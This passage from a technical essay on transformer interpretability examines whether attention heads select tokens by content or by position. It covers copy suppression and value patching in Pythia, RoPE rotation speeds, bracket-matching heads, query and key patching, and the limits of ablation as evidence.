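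The evidence from other models is more limited. McDougall and colleagues found heads with a similar selection pattern in GPT-2 Medium, and weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open models.

### Replacing only the value

Weight-based measures predict what a head would write under idealised conditions. A more direct test changes what the source position supplies in a running model and checks whether the output follows. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) ran this test with the Mary and John task on the Pythia models, whose developers saved many checkpoints during training. Early in training, these models go through a phase in which they prefer the repeated name, "John", to the correct answer, "Mary". The 160-million-parameter model, at its low point, preferred "Mary" on only 31.7% of prompts.

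For each model, Dahiya and Blondin used one set of prompts to find heads that contributed to this mistake. They then kept the same heads and, on new prompts, replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had no repeated name. This moved the preference towards "Mary" in all four models they tested. This shows that the heads contribute to the mistake, but not that they carry a name. They might, for example, respond to the repetition in some less specific way.

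To find out, Dahiya and Blondin ran a second prompt that had a different name at the first mention of "John" and still had "John" at the second. They took the selected heads' value vectors at the first mention from this run and inserted them into the original run. The text, the keys and the second mention all stayed the same. If the heads only responded to repetition, they should have continued to support "John". Instead, their support moved to the substituted name:

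| Model | Heads in the set | Change in the repeated name's logit | Change in the substituted name's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, trained separately | 12 | −0.48 | +0.55 |
| Pythia 160M | 21 | −2.03 | +2.26 |
| Pythia 410M | 17 | −0.73 | +0.75 |
| Pythia 1B | 22 | −0.36 | +0.42 |

The two changes are nearly equal and opposite in every model, which is strong evidence that the sets as a whole copy the identity of the name, but doesn't show that every head in a set does. The heads are also spread over many layers, so a changed output from an early head can affect where a later one attends.

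Results from the older kind of measure mostly agree with this one. In the released 160M model, Dahiya and Blondin identified the five heads that wrote most strongly in favour of the repeated name. All five belong to the set of 21, and four passed a check based on their attention and OV circuits. But the same study found a direction in the model's internal vectors that could be used to read whether a name was a duplicate. If this information had been causing the early mistake, removing the direction would have improved the model. Removing it made the mistake worse, which shows that being able to read information from a vector doesn't establish what that information does.

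### Copying heads during training

Suppression developed after copying in these models. In the 160M model, the head that later did most to suppress "John" gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at the model's low point. A thousand training steps later, the head gave that token 85%, and the model had begun to recover. Dahiya and Blondin also put the fully trained version of this head into the early model, which closed 35% of the gap in the preference for the right name. The same procedure closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model.

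We would expect this order if suppression develops to correct naive copying, one of three explanations McDougall and colleagues had offered without testing them. It doesn't prove that explanation, because Dahiya and Blondin didn't change how copying developed to see whether suppression changed with it. They also didn't show that the Pythia head selects its target the way L10H7 does, by searching for the token the model is about to predict.

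When Dahiya and Blondin followed the same sets of copying heads to later checkpoints, as the model recovered, the heads' harmful effect became much smaller and less consistent, and in the released 160M model the set eventually became helpful. They report the value replacement only for the low points, so it isn't clear whether the heads still copied names later on. They may have, since a head that copies any name it attends to can go from harmful to helpful by attending to "Mary" instead of "John", without any change to its OV circuit.

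Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) claim more directly in *From Copying to Composition* that heads favouring a copied answer remain active. Their prompts define endings for made-up words and then ask for a new combination of them. In one prompt, "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak", so the "big many" form of "wug" is "wug-or-nak". The closest example in the prompt is a "big one" word, and a model that copies that word's endings answers "wug-or-um".

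OLMo-2-7B, a model with public checkpoints, preferred the copied form early in training, but after 630 billion tokens it gave the correct form slightly more probability. At several checkpoints, Yang and colleagues silenced the five heads that pushed hardest towards the copied form. This helped the correct form as much at 1,049 billion tokens as at 168 billion, so heads of this kind still had an effect after the model's preference had changed.

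That supports only part of the claim that copying heads persist. Yang and colleagues selected the five heads anew at each checkpoint, so the heads at 1,049 billion tokens may not be the earlier ones. They also selected heads by how much each one favoured the copied answer, and did not test whether the heads' output changed to match a substituted ending.

The heads' direct push towards the copied form had also almost vanished, falling from a peak of 0.71 nats (a unit of log-probability) after 9 billion tokens to below 0.10 by 336 billion. Most of the later effect must therefore have come through other components. In the final OLMo-2-7B, silencing the heads had a clearly larger effect than silencing random ones in only one of two tests. In Qwen3-8B, which almost never prefers the copied form, the effect was no larger than for random heads.

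## Selecting by content and selecting by position

The distinction between selecting by content and selecting by position predates the transformer. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) describes a neural network with two ways of choosing where to read in an external memory. Content-based addressing compares each memory location with a vector that the network produces, so the network can retrieve an exact item from a rough version of part of it. Location-based addressing uses only the location, which suits variables whose contents are arbitrary. The paper calls content-based addressing strictly more general, because the content of a location could include the location itself, but some forms of generalisation in the experiments required location-based addressing as a separate operation.

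A token's content and its position can both affect the same attention score, and an attention head has no separate operations for selecting by one or the other. To find out which determines the head's choice, we have to vary them separately, for example by moving tokens to different positions.

### Definitions

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines the two kinds of selection by what happens to the scores when the keys change places. For a fixed query, let $s(k, p)$ be the score the head would give key $k$ at position $p$. In the original text, key $k$ is at position $k$, so the actual scores are $s(1,1)$, $s(2,2)$ and so on. The other values are scores for rearranged texts.

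The head acts positionally if the score $s(k, p)$ of key $k$ at position $p$ depends only on $p$, so the score at a position is the same whichever key is there. It acts symbolically if $s(k, p)$ depends only on $k$, so each key keeps its score when it moves. Acting symbolically is pure selection by content. Both definitions apply to a head on one particular text and query, and they exclude the current token's own score.

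A head can meet both definitions only if its attention to the earlier tokens is uniform. For any two positions $j$ and $k$, let $s(j,k)$ be the score key $j$ gets when placed at position $k$. If the head acts symbolically, moving a key doesn't change its score, so $s(j,k) = s(j,j)$. If it also acts positionally, replacing the key at a position doesn't change the score there, so $s(j,k) = s(k,k)$. The actual scores $s(j,j)$ and $s(k,k)$ are therefore equal for every pair of positions.

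The exclusion theorem of Urrutia and colleagues extends this to heads that only nearly meet the definitions. Draw $j$ and $k$ independently and at random from the earlier positions, and let

$$P = \mathbb{E}\big[(s(k,j) - s(j,j))^2\big], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\big[(s(j,k) - s(j,j))^2\big]$$

$P$ measures how much the score at a position changes when another key moves in, and is zero for a positional head. $S$ measures how much a key's score changes when it moves elsewhere, and is zero for a symbolic one. The theorem states that the variance of the actual scores is at most $P + S$. The proof splits the difference between two actual scores into a change of key and a change of position:

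$$s(j,j) - s(k,k) = \big[s(j,j) - s(k,j)\big] + \big[s(k,j) - s(k,k)\big]$$

The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, and a variance is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws, so the factors of two cancel. If $P$ and $S$ are both small, the scores barely vary and attention is nearly uniform. A head that picks out one earlier token must therefore fail one or both of the definitions.

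### Two heads that one text cannot separate

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026) models an attention score as a content term plus a position term. For a fixed query, the score is the sum of one number that depends on the key and one that depends on the position.

Suppose the earlier tokens are C, B and A, in that order. Head 1 adds 4 to the score of A and 2 to the score at position 3. Head 2 adds 2 to the score of A and 4 to the score at position 3. In this text A stands at position 3, so it has a score of 6 in both heads and the other tokens have 0. Ignoring the current token, the weights before and after swapping A and C are:

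| Head | Order | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | C, B, A | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Head 2 | C, B, A | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Head 1 | A, B, C | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Head 2 | A, B, C | 11.7% | 1.6% | 86.7% |

After the swap, head 1 attends to A at position 1, while head 2 still attends to position 3, which now holds C. We could not have predicted this difference from the original attention pattern. Examining more texts would not help if A were always at position 3. Natural text has many such regularities. For example, a start-of-text marker is always the first token, so a head that attends to it might be selecting either the marker or the first position.

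Both heads select partly by content and partly by position. For head 1, $P$ is 7.1 and $S$ is 1.8, and for head 2 the values are reversed. The variance of the original scores is 8, just under the theorem's limit of 8.9. After the swap, the token favored by the larger term gets the most weight, but the token favored by the smaller term still gets 11.7%. If both terms were 4, token A and the token at position 3 would each get 49.5% after the swap, and the head would return a blend of their values.

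A head's behavior also depends on the text. Head 1 selects by content whenever A is present, but if the text contained no A, only its position term would be left, so it would select by position and put 79% of its weight on position 3.

### Block-swap scores in trained models

To apply the definitions to real models, Urrutia and colleagues divide a prompt into blocks and record the average attention weight on each. They swap two blocks and compare the pair of weights before and after. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the new pair and the old pair in the same order, so it is 1 if all the weight stays in place. The symbolic score is the cosine similarity between the new pair and the old pair reversed, so it is 1 if all the weight moves with the block.

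For the swap in the table, with each token as its own block, head 1 has a positional score of 0.14 and a symbolic score of 0.99, and head 2 has the reverse. Swapping C and B, which neither head attended to in the original text, would give 1 on both scores, since the two weights are equal before and after. Urrutia and colleagues therefore average over several swaps and count a swap more heavily when the two blocks have very different weights.

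Their prompts list 256 names with colours, such as "Alice likes the color Red", and end with a question about one person's colour. In Gemma 2 2B, heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, and heads in late layers were more symbolic. When the question was about the first pair in the list, symbolic behaviour predominated across the model, as it did in two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen2 models with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. When the question was about pairs nearer the end of the list, positional behaviour gradually came to predominate in Gemma, so how positional a model looks depends on where the answer is, even within a single task.

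Urrutia and colleagues also found that heads with high positional scores tended to have low symbolic ones. They take this as strong support for their theorem, but much of the pattern follows from how the scores are defined. If nearly all of a pair's weight is on one block before the swap, the two scores are the cosine and sine of the same angle. Their squares add up to 1, so one score can rise only if the other falls, whatever the head does.

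High scores on both measures are also ambiguous. They can mean that attention is flat, as the theorem would suggest, but the head with two equal terms of 4 also scores 0.71 on both, because it starts out sharply focused on one token and then splits its weight. Both scores must be close to 1 to imply that the blocks had nearly equal weights.

The measurements also differ from the definitions in that they use attention weights rather than scores and rearrange the prompt rather than moving only the keys. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), which adopts the same scores, closes part of this gap by stating the definitions informally for attention weights. But in a deep model, moving text can also change what earlier layers write at each token, so a late head may not receive the same keys in a new order. Intervening on the keys directly avoids this problem.

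### How RoPE provides for both

In Gemma 7B, RoPE divides each head's queries and keys into 128 rotating pairs of entries. The fastest turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the slowest by about 0.0001 radians. If a pair turns by $g$ radians per token, the query and key parts have lengths $\lVert q \rVert$ and $\lVert k \rVert$, and the angle between them before rotation is $\phi$, the pair's contribution to the dot product at a distance of $t$ tokens is

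$$\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert k \rVert \cos(\phi + g t)$$

Suppose the query and key match perfectly, so that $\phi = 0$, and both have length 1:

| Distance in tokens | Fast pair (1 radian per token) | Slow pair (0.0001 radians per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.95 | 0.54 |
| 30,000 | −0.60 | −0.99 |

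The fast pair is bad at matching content because moving a matching token by three places turns a match into a mismatch. The same sensitivity makes it good at telling neighbouring positions apart. A head can attend to the previous token if every token has the same key and the same query, with the angle between them set so that the contribution peaks at a distance of 1. A single fast pair almost peaks again six tokens further back, but pairs with other speeds have their next peaks at other distances, so the sum over pairs still favours the previous token.

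Barbero and colleagues proved that, for texts up to any fixed length, longer query and key vectors can make such a head as sharp as desired. They also proved that a head without positional encoding can't do this by itself. In a text with a start marker and then the same token twice, the two copies have identical keys, so neither can get more than half the weight. The proof doesn't apply to later layers, which can receive position information from earlier ones.

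Gemma 7B has a previous-token head of this kind in its first layer. On one short text, its scores for the previous token were between about 14 and 35, compared with −1 to 5 for the current token. Barbero and colleagues found that such heads relied on the fastest pairs, but that across the whole model, queries and keys were much longer in the slow pairs. They suspect that the slow pairs carry meaning. But the lengths of the query and key only limit how much a pair can contribute to the score, because the contribution also depends on the angle between them.

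Urrutia and colleagues tested the effect of rotation speed more directly by training small one-head models with a single rotating pair. In one task, the model had to find the pair containing a given symbol in a list of symbol-number pairs. In another, it had to find the symbol at a numbered position. Slow rotation worked for the first task but not the second, and the reverse was true of faster rotation. Because the models had the same design at each speed, the results show that speed affects what a head can learn, at least in a model this small.

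When rotation was too slow for the position task, accuracy also depended on the answer's position and was lowest in the middle of the list. Slow rotation gives neighbouring positions similar scores, so an answer in the middle can be confused with positions on both sides, while an answer at either end has close neighbours on only one side.

### Why slow rotations fail over long contexts

A slow pair has the same problem as a fast pair, but at longer distances. In the table, the slow pair has turned a match into a mismatch by 30,000 tokens. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head with a single rotating pair can't reliably attend to a target token in a long enough text. They move the target to a distance where its score is negative. If it still has the highest score, they move another token to a distance where that token's score is positive, so that it outscores the target.

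This may explain why developers slow the rotations further for long texts. With the original base of 10,000, the slowest pair would make about two full turns over Llama 3's context of 128,000 tokens. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, which reduces the rotation to about a quarter of a radian.

Barbero and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch to test the effect of removing the slowest rotations. Stopping the slowest quarter of the pairs from rotating lowered perplexity from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia and by less than 0.001 on a set of instructions. Stopping the fastest quarter instead lowered perplexity very slightly on Wikipedia but raised it on the instructions. These results show that a model can do without the slowest rotations, but they provide little evidence about long contexts because the texts were only about 8,000 tokens long.

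A slow pair can also help a head select by position rather than content. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) describes such a pair in a head of Phi-1, a small model with a context of 2,048 tokens. The pair makes less than half a turn over the whole context, and its average query and key vectors are longer than those of any other pair in the head. These two vectors point in such different directions that the pair's contribution to the score is negative at every distance. Over the nearest 50 tokens, it lowers all scores by about the same amount, which the softmax cancels out. Further back, it suppresses tokens that the faster pairs would otherwise favour, which helps the head attend to nearby tokens.

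The same pair also creates the head's attention sinks. Of more than 800 tokens, only a document marker and the first newline had keys that gave a positive contribution. So a single slow pair can distinguish tokens by both distance and content.

Fast and slow pairs don't correspond neatly to the two terms of the additive model either. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) points out that the angle $\phi$ comes from the query and key, so their content also shifts the distance at which a pair contributes most. A change of 0.1 radians in $\phi$ shifts this distance by a tenth of a token for the fastest pair and by 1,000 tokens for the slowest. A sum of separate content and position terms therefore only approximates RoPE.

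### Cases that test the definitions

If all the earlier tokens have the same key, permuting them leaves the attention weight at each position unchanged under RoPE or no positional encoding. Every head therefore acts positionally on that text, even one that normally selects a name by its content. Without positional encoding, every head also acts symbolically, and its attention is uniform. We therefore learn little from a positional result unless the text contains keys that the head could have distinguished.

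The definitions also don't distinguish selecting a fixed position from selecting a fixed distance from the query. When the query is at position 5, "position 3" and "two tokens back" pick the same token, and permuting the keys can't tell them apart, but changing the length of the text can. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) reports on one-head models trained on texts of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token just before the last one. At 48 tokens, the RoPE model was still 83% accurate, while a model with learned position vectors was near the chance level of 5%. The RoPE model's attention always peaked at the right distance, and its accuracy fell as the weights flattened. The other model's attention stayed at a position within the range seen in training.

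One head in Gemma 7B selects by both content and position. Barbero and colleagues found that it attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, as it does from the "m" in "I'm", and otherwise to the start-of-text marker. An apostrophe in the previous position scores about 7, the marker scores about 2, and everything else scores below zero. The head is neither positional nor symbolic on "I'm", because moving or replacing the apostrophe would change the score.

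Separate content and position terms are enough to produce this behaviour. Suppose an ordinary token has a score of −8, being an apostrophe adds 7.5, and being the previous token adds another 7.5. The marker has a score of 2, which acts as a threshold. An apostrophe in the previous position scores 7 and exceeds it, while an apostrophe elsewhere, or another token in the previous position, scores −0.5 and does not.

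Barbero and colleagues attribute the marker's role to one slowly rotating pair of dimensions, which adds about 1.6 to the marker's score and subtracts about 5.3 from the scores of other tokens (after the division by $\sqrt{d}$). Over 8,000 tokens, this pair rotates by about a quarter turn. According to the vectors they report, its contribution to the marker's score stays positive over that distance because the marker's key starts about 43 degrees to one side of the query and ends about 51 degrees to the other. If the key and query had started perfectly aligned, the contribution would have fallen to about zero.

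The block-swap scores would be unreliable for this head. If a swap moves the apostrophe away from its place, the attention weight goes to the marker and both swapped blocks get almost none. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the weights, so the scores would depend on which of two negligible weights is larger.

In other heads, the content of the query determines which position the head reads. Singh and colleagues trained a single head on texts in which the last token indicated whether to copy the token one place back or three places back. The head learned to do both on texts of the lengths it had trained on. For three places back, its average scores peaked at that distance. For one place back, they peaked at the current token, next to the target. Singh and colleagues think the current token's content keeps the head from attending to that token.

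Urrutia and colleagues designed a similar head for their task of finding a numbered position. Every key is the same vector, and the number in the query sets the angle at which the score peaks. They proved that this head is purely positional, because rearranging the keys doesn't change the scores. Changing the number still changes where the head attends, but their definition of "positional" allows this because it only requires that the content of the keys not matter. The additive model of Han and colleagues can't describe such a head with a single set of position terms, because those terms don't depend on the query's content.

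Urrutia and colleagues also considered the task of finding the last of several pairs that contain a given symbol. This requires using content to find the matching pairs and position to choose the last one. They proved that no simple one-head model that solves this task can act purely positionally or purely symbolically. Two rotary pairs are enough to solve it if one doesn't rotate and compares symbols, while the other rotates slowly and favours recent tokens. The preference for recent tokens has to be weak, or the head could favour a recent pair without the symbol over an earlier pair that contains it.

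This head would look positional under one swap and symbolic under another. If we swap two matching pairs, the greatest weight stays at the later position, as it would for a positional head. If we swap the last match with an unrelated pair further on, the greatest weight moves with the match, as it would for a symbolic head.

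## Tests that separate the two kinds of selection

Nested brackets are a good test for separating content from position. In "( [ ] [ ]", the next closing bracket has to match the latest opener that is still open, which is the "(" at the start, so the answer is ")". Adding another "[ ]" at the end moves this opener two tokens further away, but the answer stays the same. Replacing "(" with "{" changes the answer to "}" while the opener stays in place.

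Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, gave Pythia-1B strings of four bracket types nested up to 16 deep. When the next token was a closing bracket, the model's top prediction was correct about 61% of the time. L14H1 (layer 14, head 1) is one of the heads that fetch the type of the matching opening bracket. Of the tests for how such a head selects its source token, reading its attention weights gives the weakest evidence, and replacing its keys and queries gives stronger evidence. Removing the head instead tests whether the model needs it.

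### Reading attention maps

The simplest test is to record where the head attends across many texts in which content and position vary independently. If the matching opener moved, L14H1's attention would follow it if the head selected by content, but would stay at the same place or the same distance back if it selected by position. The block-swap scores of Urrutia and colleagues summarise this kind of comparison.

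Ji and colleagues measured how often L14H1 gave its largest weight to the matching opener, counting all distances from 2 to 24 tokens equally. It did so in 17.57% of cases. A head that always attended the same number of tokens back would be right at only one of these distances, which would give it less than 10%. (The distance changes in steps of two, because the brackets in between come in pairs.)

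This result does not rule out a kind of positional selection. Earlier layers might work out how far back the matching opener is, and the query might then direct the head to that distance, whatever token is there. The attention map would look the same as if the head had selected the opener by its content. Pythia-1B has some of this distance information. A linear probe on the residual stream entering layer 2 could predict 59% of the variation in the distance to the latest open bracket.

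L14H1's attention is also far from near-one-hot. In more than 80% of these cases, its largest weight was on a token other than the matching opener, and in a related experiment the matching opener received an average weight of only 0.18. This average could come from a head that always spreads its attention widely, or from one that attends sharply to the matching opener in about a fifth of cases and misses it in the rest. A miss can still be useful because, with only four types of bracket, a string often contains several openers of the same type, and attending to the wrong one may still supply the right type.

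### Splitting the score

A second test divides the score into a part that depends on content and a part that depends on position, then recomputes the attention weights from each part alone. The positional part should reproduce the attention of a head that selects by position, and the content part should reproduce that of a head that selects by content.

In GPT-2 small, this is almost possible in the first layer, where the input at each position is a token embedding plus a position vector. The obstacle is layer normalisation, which divides this sum by its length, and the length depends on both vectors. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, therefore uses an approximation. Write $e_j$ for the embedding of the token at position $j$, $p_j$ for the position vector there, and $i$ for the current position. Apart from a constant factor, the key is approximately

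$$\frac{W_K(e_j + p_j)}{\lVert e_j + p_j \rVert} \approx \frac{W_K(e_j + p_i)}{\lVert e_j + p_i \rVert} + \frac{W_K(p_j - p_i)}{\sqrt{\lVert p_j \rVert^2 + C^2}}$$

The first term treats every token as if it stood at the current position, so it varies only with the token. The second term corrects for the actual position. It is divided by $C$, the midpoint of the range of embedding lengths, instead of by the length of the token's own embedding, so it no longer depends on which token is there.

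Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, a sum of two terms becomes a product of two factors:

$$a_j \approx \frac{\pi_j\, c_j}{\sum_{l \le i} \pi_l\, c_l}$$

Here $c_j$ is the content factor, and $\pi_j$ is what Gibson calls the positional kernel, the attention the head would give position $j$ if all the tokens were identical. Suppose the kernel is 0.8 at the first of two positions and 0.2 at the second, and their content factors are 1 and 8. The products are 0.8 and 1.6, so the second position gets two thirds of the weight even though the kernel is larger at the first.

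Gibson found three kinds of kernel in the first layer. Some heads favoured nearby positions, some had a preference that declined slowly with distance, and some had almost no positional preference. In the six heads he analysed further, the approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention weight to the wrong positions. He chose these heads because they spread their attention broadly and depend only weakly on content, so we can infer little from the 5% figure about how well the method would work for a select-and-copy head. The method is also limited to the first layer, because heads there mix content with position in the input to later layers.

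A model's designers can make the split exact. In *Parabolic Positional Encoding*, Øhrstrøm, Cabral Muchacho and colleagues (2026) propose an encoding for vision models in which each attention score is the sum of a distance term, a direction term and an ordinary query-key dot product. The positional part still depends on the query's content, because the token at the query position sets the strength of the distance and direction terms.

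Pythia's design allows another exact split, because RoPE rotates only a quarter of each head's query and key entries. L14H1 has 64 rotated entries and 192 unrotated ones, and its score is the sum of their contributions. Ji and colleagues recomputed the attention from each set:

| Entries in the score | Largest weight on the matching opener |
|---|---|
| All 256 | 17.57% |
| 192 unrotated | 15.27% |
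| 64 rotated | 0.041% |

Using only the unrotated entries, the head finds the opener nearly as often as it does with all of them. RoPE encodes distance only in the rotated entries, so this is evidence against the query specifying a distance calculated earlier. The rotated entries seem to help slightly when combined with the unrotated ones, perhaps by separating openers with similar keys. The comparison excludes the closest openers, where a preference for nearby tokens would be enough to give the right answer.

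The split is arithmetically exact, but it doesn't cleanly divide content from position. The rotated entries also depend on the tokens, and the unrotated ones can carry position information that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream. Ji and colleagues extracted 32 directions from the stream's average state at each position. So the 15.27% shows that the head can often find the opener without RoPE's distance information, but not that it matches the bracket's type.

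Under the definitions of Urrutia and colleagues, a head without positional encoding acts symbolically on every text, so finding symbolic behaviour after switching off RoPE in a trained head shows nothing about the original head. Switching off RoPE also changes the computation, because training adjusted the queries and keys to work with the rotation. The informative part of the result for L14H1 is that the remaining entries still select the right token. To check this, the location of the largest weight is a better measure than its size, which would change if all the scores merely became smaller.

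### Swapping a key at a fixed position

A more direct test changes only the content at one position. Ji and colleagues replaced L14H1's key at the matching opener with a key from another string that had a different type of opener at the same position, so the rotation was identical and only the key's content differed. If the head selected purely by position, its attention to that position would stay the same.

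Over 6,212 pairs of strings, the average weight on the matching opener fell by about two thirds, from 0.1833 to 0.0632. If these averages described a single case, the opener's score would have dropped by about 1.2, reducing its weight relative to every other token by a factor of 3.3. The test rules out purely positional selection for L14H1 without removing any part of the head's computation.

It is less clear which part of the content matters, because a key from another string can differ in more than bracket type. The donor bracket may have been nested at a different depth, or its partner may have come sooner. A useful control would be to swap in the key of a same-type opener from another string. If attention fell just as far, bracket type would not be the reason. The remaining weight of 0.0632 may not be due to position either, since the new key still comes from an opening bracket and may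 partly match the query.

By definition, a head that selects by content would follow the original key to a new position. The swap also doesn't show that the head would do this, so an experimenter has to move the key to test it.

### Patching the query

Replacing a head's query changes what the head searches for without changing the text or the keys. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did this in Llama-3.3-70B in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, using prompts that list several objects and then ask for one of a certain kind. They recorded the queries of selected heads at the end of a prompt that asked for a fruit, and inserted them into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle.

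If the query specifies content, attention should move to the fruit in the second list. If it specifies a position, attention should move to the item in the position the fruit held in the first list. If the query doesn't affect the selection, attention should stay on the vehicle. In a good test, these three outcomes fall on different items.

Patching the queries of 79 heads made the model choose the item that fitted the new request in 86.3% of cases, while patching 79 random heads never did. Sen Sharma and colleagues recorded the queries before the rotation was applied, so the patch did not carry over the rotation for the old position. They also tried source prompts that asked for a fruit when the list contained none. The patch still worked in 80% of cases, so the queries don't simply store a particular answer such as "plum".

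The queries did contain some information about the answer's position. When the patch failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the original answer's position. Averaging the queries over versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions raised the success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the 86.3% figure includes this averaging. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that queries in later layers contain output from filter heads in earlier ones.

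They then moved the keys as well. After patching in queries for a fruit, they swapped the keys of the fruit and another item that fitted neither the original nor the patched query. A head that selects by content should then attend to the other item, which now has the fruit's key. The model chose that item in 432 of 552 cases (78%). Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the definition of selection by content, because moving only the keys changed which item the answer came from.

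*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) patched queries and keys separately in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. Each image was a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the question asked for the letter inside a named shape. The paired runs differed in both image and question, so that the expected letter was different for each patch.

Suppose the question in the main run is about the star, which is in panel 5, and its image also has a heart in panel 2. The other run asks about the heart, which is in panel 4 of its image, while its star is in panel 1. The model always reads the letter from the main run's image, so the letter it gives reveals which panel it selected:

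| Inserted from the other run | What the heads match | Predicted panel | Answers as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Heart, in the main image | 2 | 81.0% |
| Keys | Star, in the other image | 1 | 83.1% |
| Queries and keys | Heart, in the other image | 4 | 95.0% |

If selection were purely positional, the model's answer would be the same whichever image the keys came from. To avoid picking heads that happened to work on particular examples, Gandikota and colleagues ranked heads on 200 pairs of runs, chose how many to patch on another 100, and reported results on 500 more.

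A query patch can fail even when the model selects by content. When the question came before the list, the patch had almost no effect in Llama. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that, with this order, the model mostly marks each item as matching or not while reading it, then retrieves the item marked as matching at the end. The model is selecting by the mark, and patching the query doesn't change which item has it.

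Patching a single filter head often failed to change the answer, because other heads still acted on the original request. The 86.3% therefore applies to a set of heads, some of which may contribute much less than others. Comparing patched heads with the same heads in ordinary use helps show whether the patch has caused artificial behavior. In *Look Before You Leap* (2023), heads that had attended to the originally requested item largely stopped doing so after the request was patched. The heads that copied the new answer worked much as they did on a reference set of prompts, though slightly more weakly.

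*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes two other controls for patches to a head's output. One is to take the patch from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, so any effect that remains can't depend on the identity of the tokens. The other is to patch an equal number of heads outside the proposed mechanism.

Experimenters should be more careful when they patch only one direction within a vector, especially a direction they have trained to produce the desired answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows why for the first layer that reads the patched vector. Let $a$ be the direction of the source token's vector that affects a head's score, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between that vector in the two runs. Replacing the whole vector changes the score by $a \cdot \Delta$. Replacing only the part along a unit vector $u$ changes it by

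$$(a \cdot u)(u \cdot \Delta) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(a \cdot \Delta + \lVert a \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\big)$$

If $a$ and $\Delta$ are at right angles, replacing the whole vector with the one from the other run has no effect on the head's score. But patching only along the direction halfway between them raises the score by half the product of their lengths. The patch can then draw attention to a token because of the direction the experimenter chose, even though the real difference between the texts would not.

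### Removing the head

Ablation can't separate content from position by itself, because both hypotheses predict worse answers when a useful head is missing.

When Sen Sharma and colleagues made the 79 filter heads at the last token attend only to the start-of-text marker, accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5% on prompts the model had previously answered correctly. Blocking random heads left accuracy at 99.6%. This shows that the model needs the filter heads for the task, but the result would be the same if those heads found the answer by its position in the list.

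Ji and colleagues removed only the part of L14H1's output that distinguishes between the four closing brackets. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, and the logit margin between the correct closing bracket and a wrong one shrank to 84% of its original size. The head contributes to the answer, but most of the margin comes from other sources in the model.

Other components can also hide a head's importance by compensating for its removal, as in GPT-2 small's name task. Pythia-1B has eight heads in its first layer. At training step 32,000, the reductions in the margin from removing each head alone added up to only 0.08, while removing all eight together reduced the 3.55 margin by 2.80. By the end of training, the two figures were much closer, at 1.33 and 1.56. A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head does nothing. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention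 Heads* avoids compensation within a layer by training a 12-layer model with one head per layer, then tests the resulting predictions in ordinary models.

The measured effect also depends on what replaces the heads' output. In another set of bracket strings, setting the output of all eight first-layer heads to zero reduced the margin by 1.78, but replacing it with its average at each position reduced the margin by only 0.14. The average keeps whatever depends on position alone, so most of the heads' contribution on these strings did not depend on the particular brackets. In natural text with brackets, the same two replacements reduced the margin by 2.28 and 1.69, so the particular content mattered much more there.

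### Natural and artificial text

In natural text, a closing bracket often comes soon after its opener, so a head that prefers recent openers will often be right without matching anything. Artificial strings can break this link, but a model trained mostly on natural text may process them differently. When Ji and colleagues removed the answer-related output of 15 components, including L14H1, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on artificial strings but only 7 on natural text. The second figure is imprecise because the natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, but the difference suggests that the model relies less on these components in natural text. All the evidence on how L14H1 selects comes from artificial strings.

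Shuffling tokens creates even stranger input. In a bracket string, it can break the nesting or change which opener is the right one, so the correct answer changes along with the positions. It is better to rearrange the string in ways that keep the answer the same. The strings "[ ] [ ] (", "[ ] ( [ ]" and "( [ ] [ ]" have the same tokens, and the next closing bracket is ")" in all three, but the matching opener is in a different place in each.

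### A short procedure

1. Vary the place. Put the same target at several positions in texts of equal length, and check whether the head's attention follows it. For multiple-choice questions, this includes repeating each question with the options in a different order. If moving the text would also change what earlier layers write, exchange the keys of two positions directly, using the keys from before the rotation.

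2. Vary the content. At a fixed position, replace the target's key with one from a different kind of token, and compare the effect with that of a key from the same kind of token in another text. Then patch the query with a different request, making sure that the item with the requested content and the item in the old answer's place are different. Repeat the patch on an equal number of random heads.

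3. Check the output. Replace the value at the selected position, as Dahiya and Blondin did with names, and see whether the model's prediction changes to match. Then ablate the head, first alone and then together with heads that might compensate for it, and compare zero with average replacement.

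## How queries and keys come to match: from repeated tokens to shared meaning

A head can select by content only if it has learned queries and keys that match. The simplest heads learn to match particular pairs of tokens. Others match a token with an earlier copy of itself, and in large models some match a request such as "find the fruit" with any word that satisfies it.

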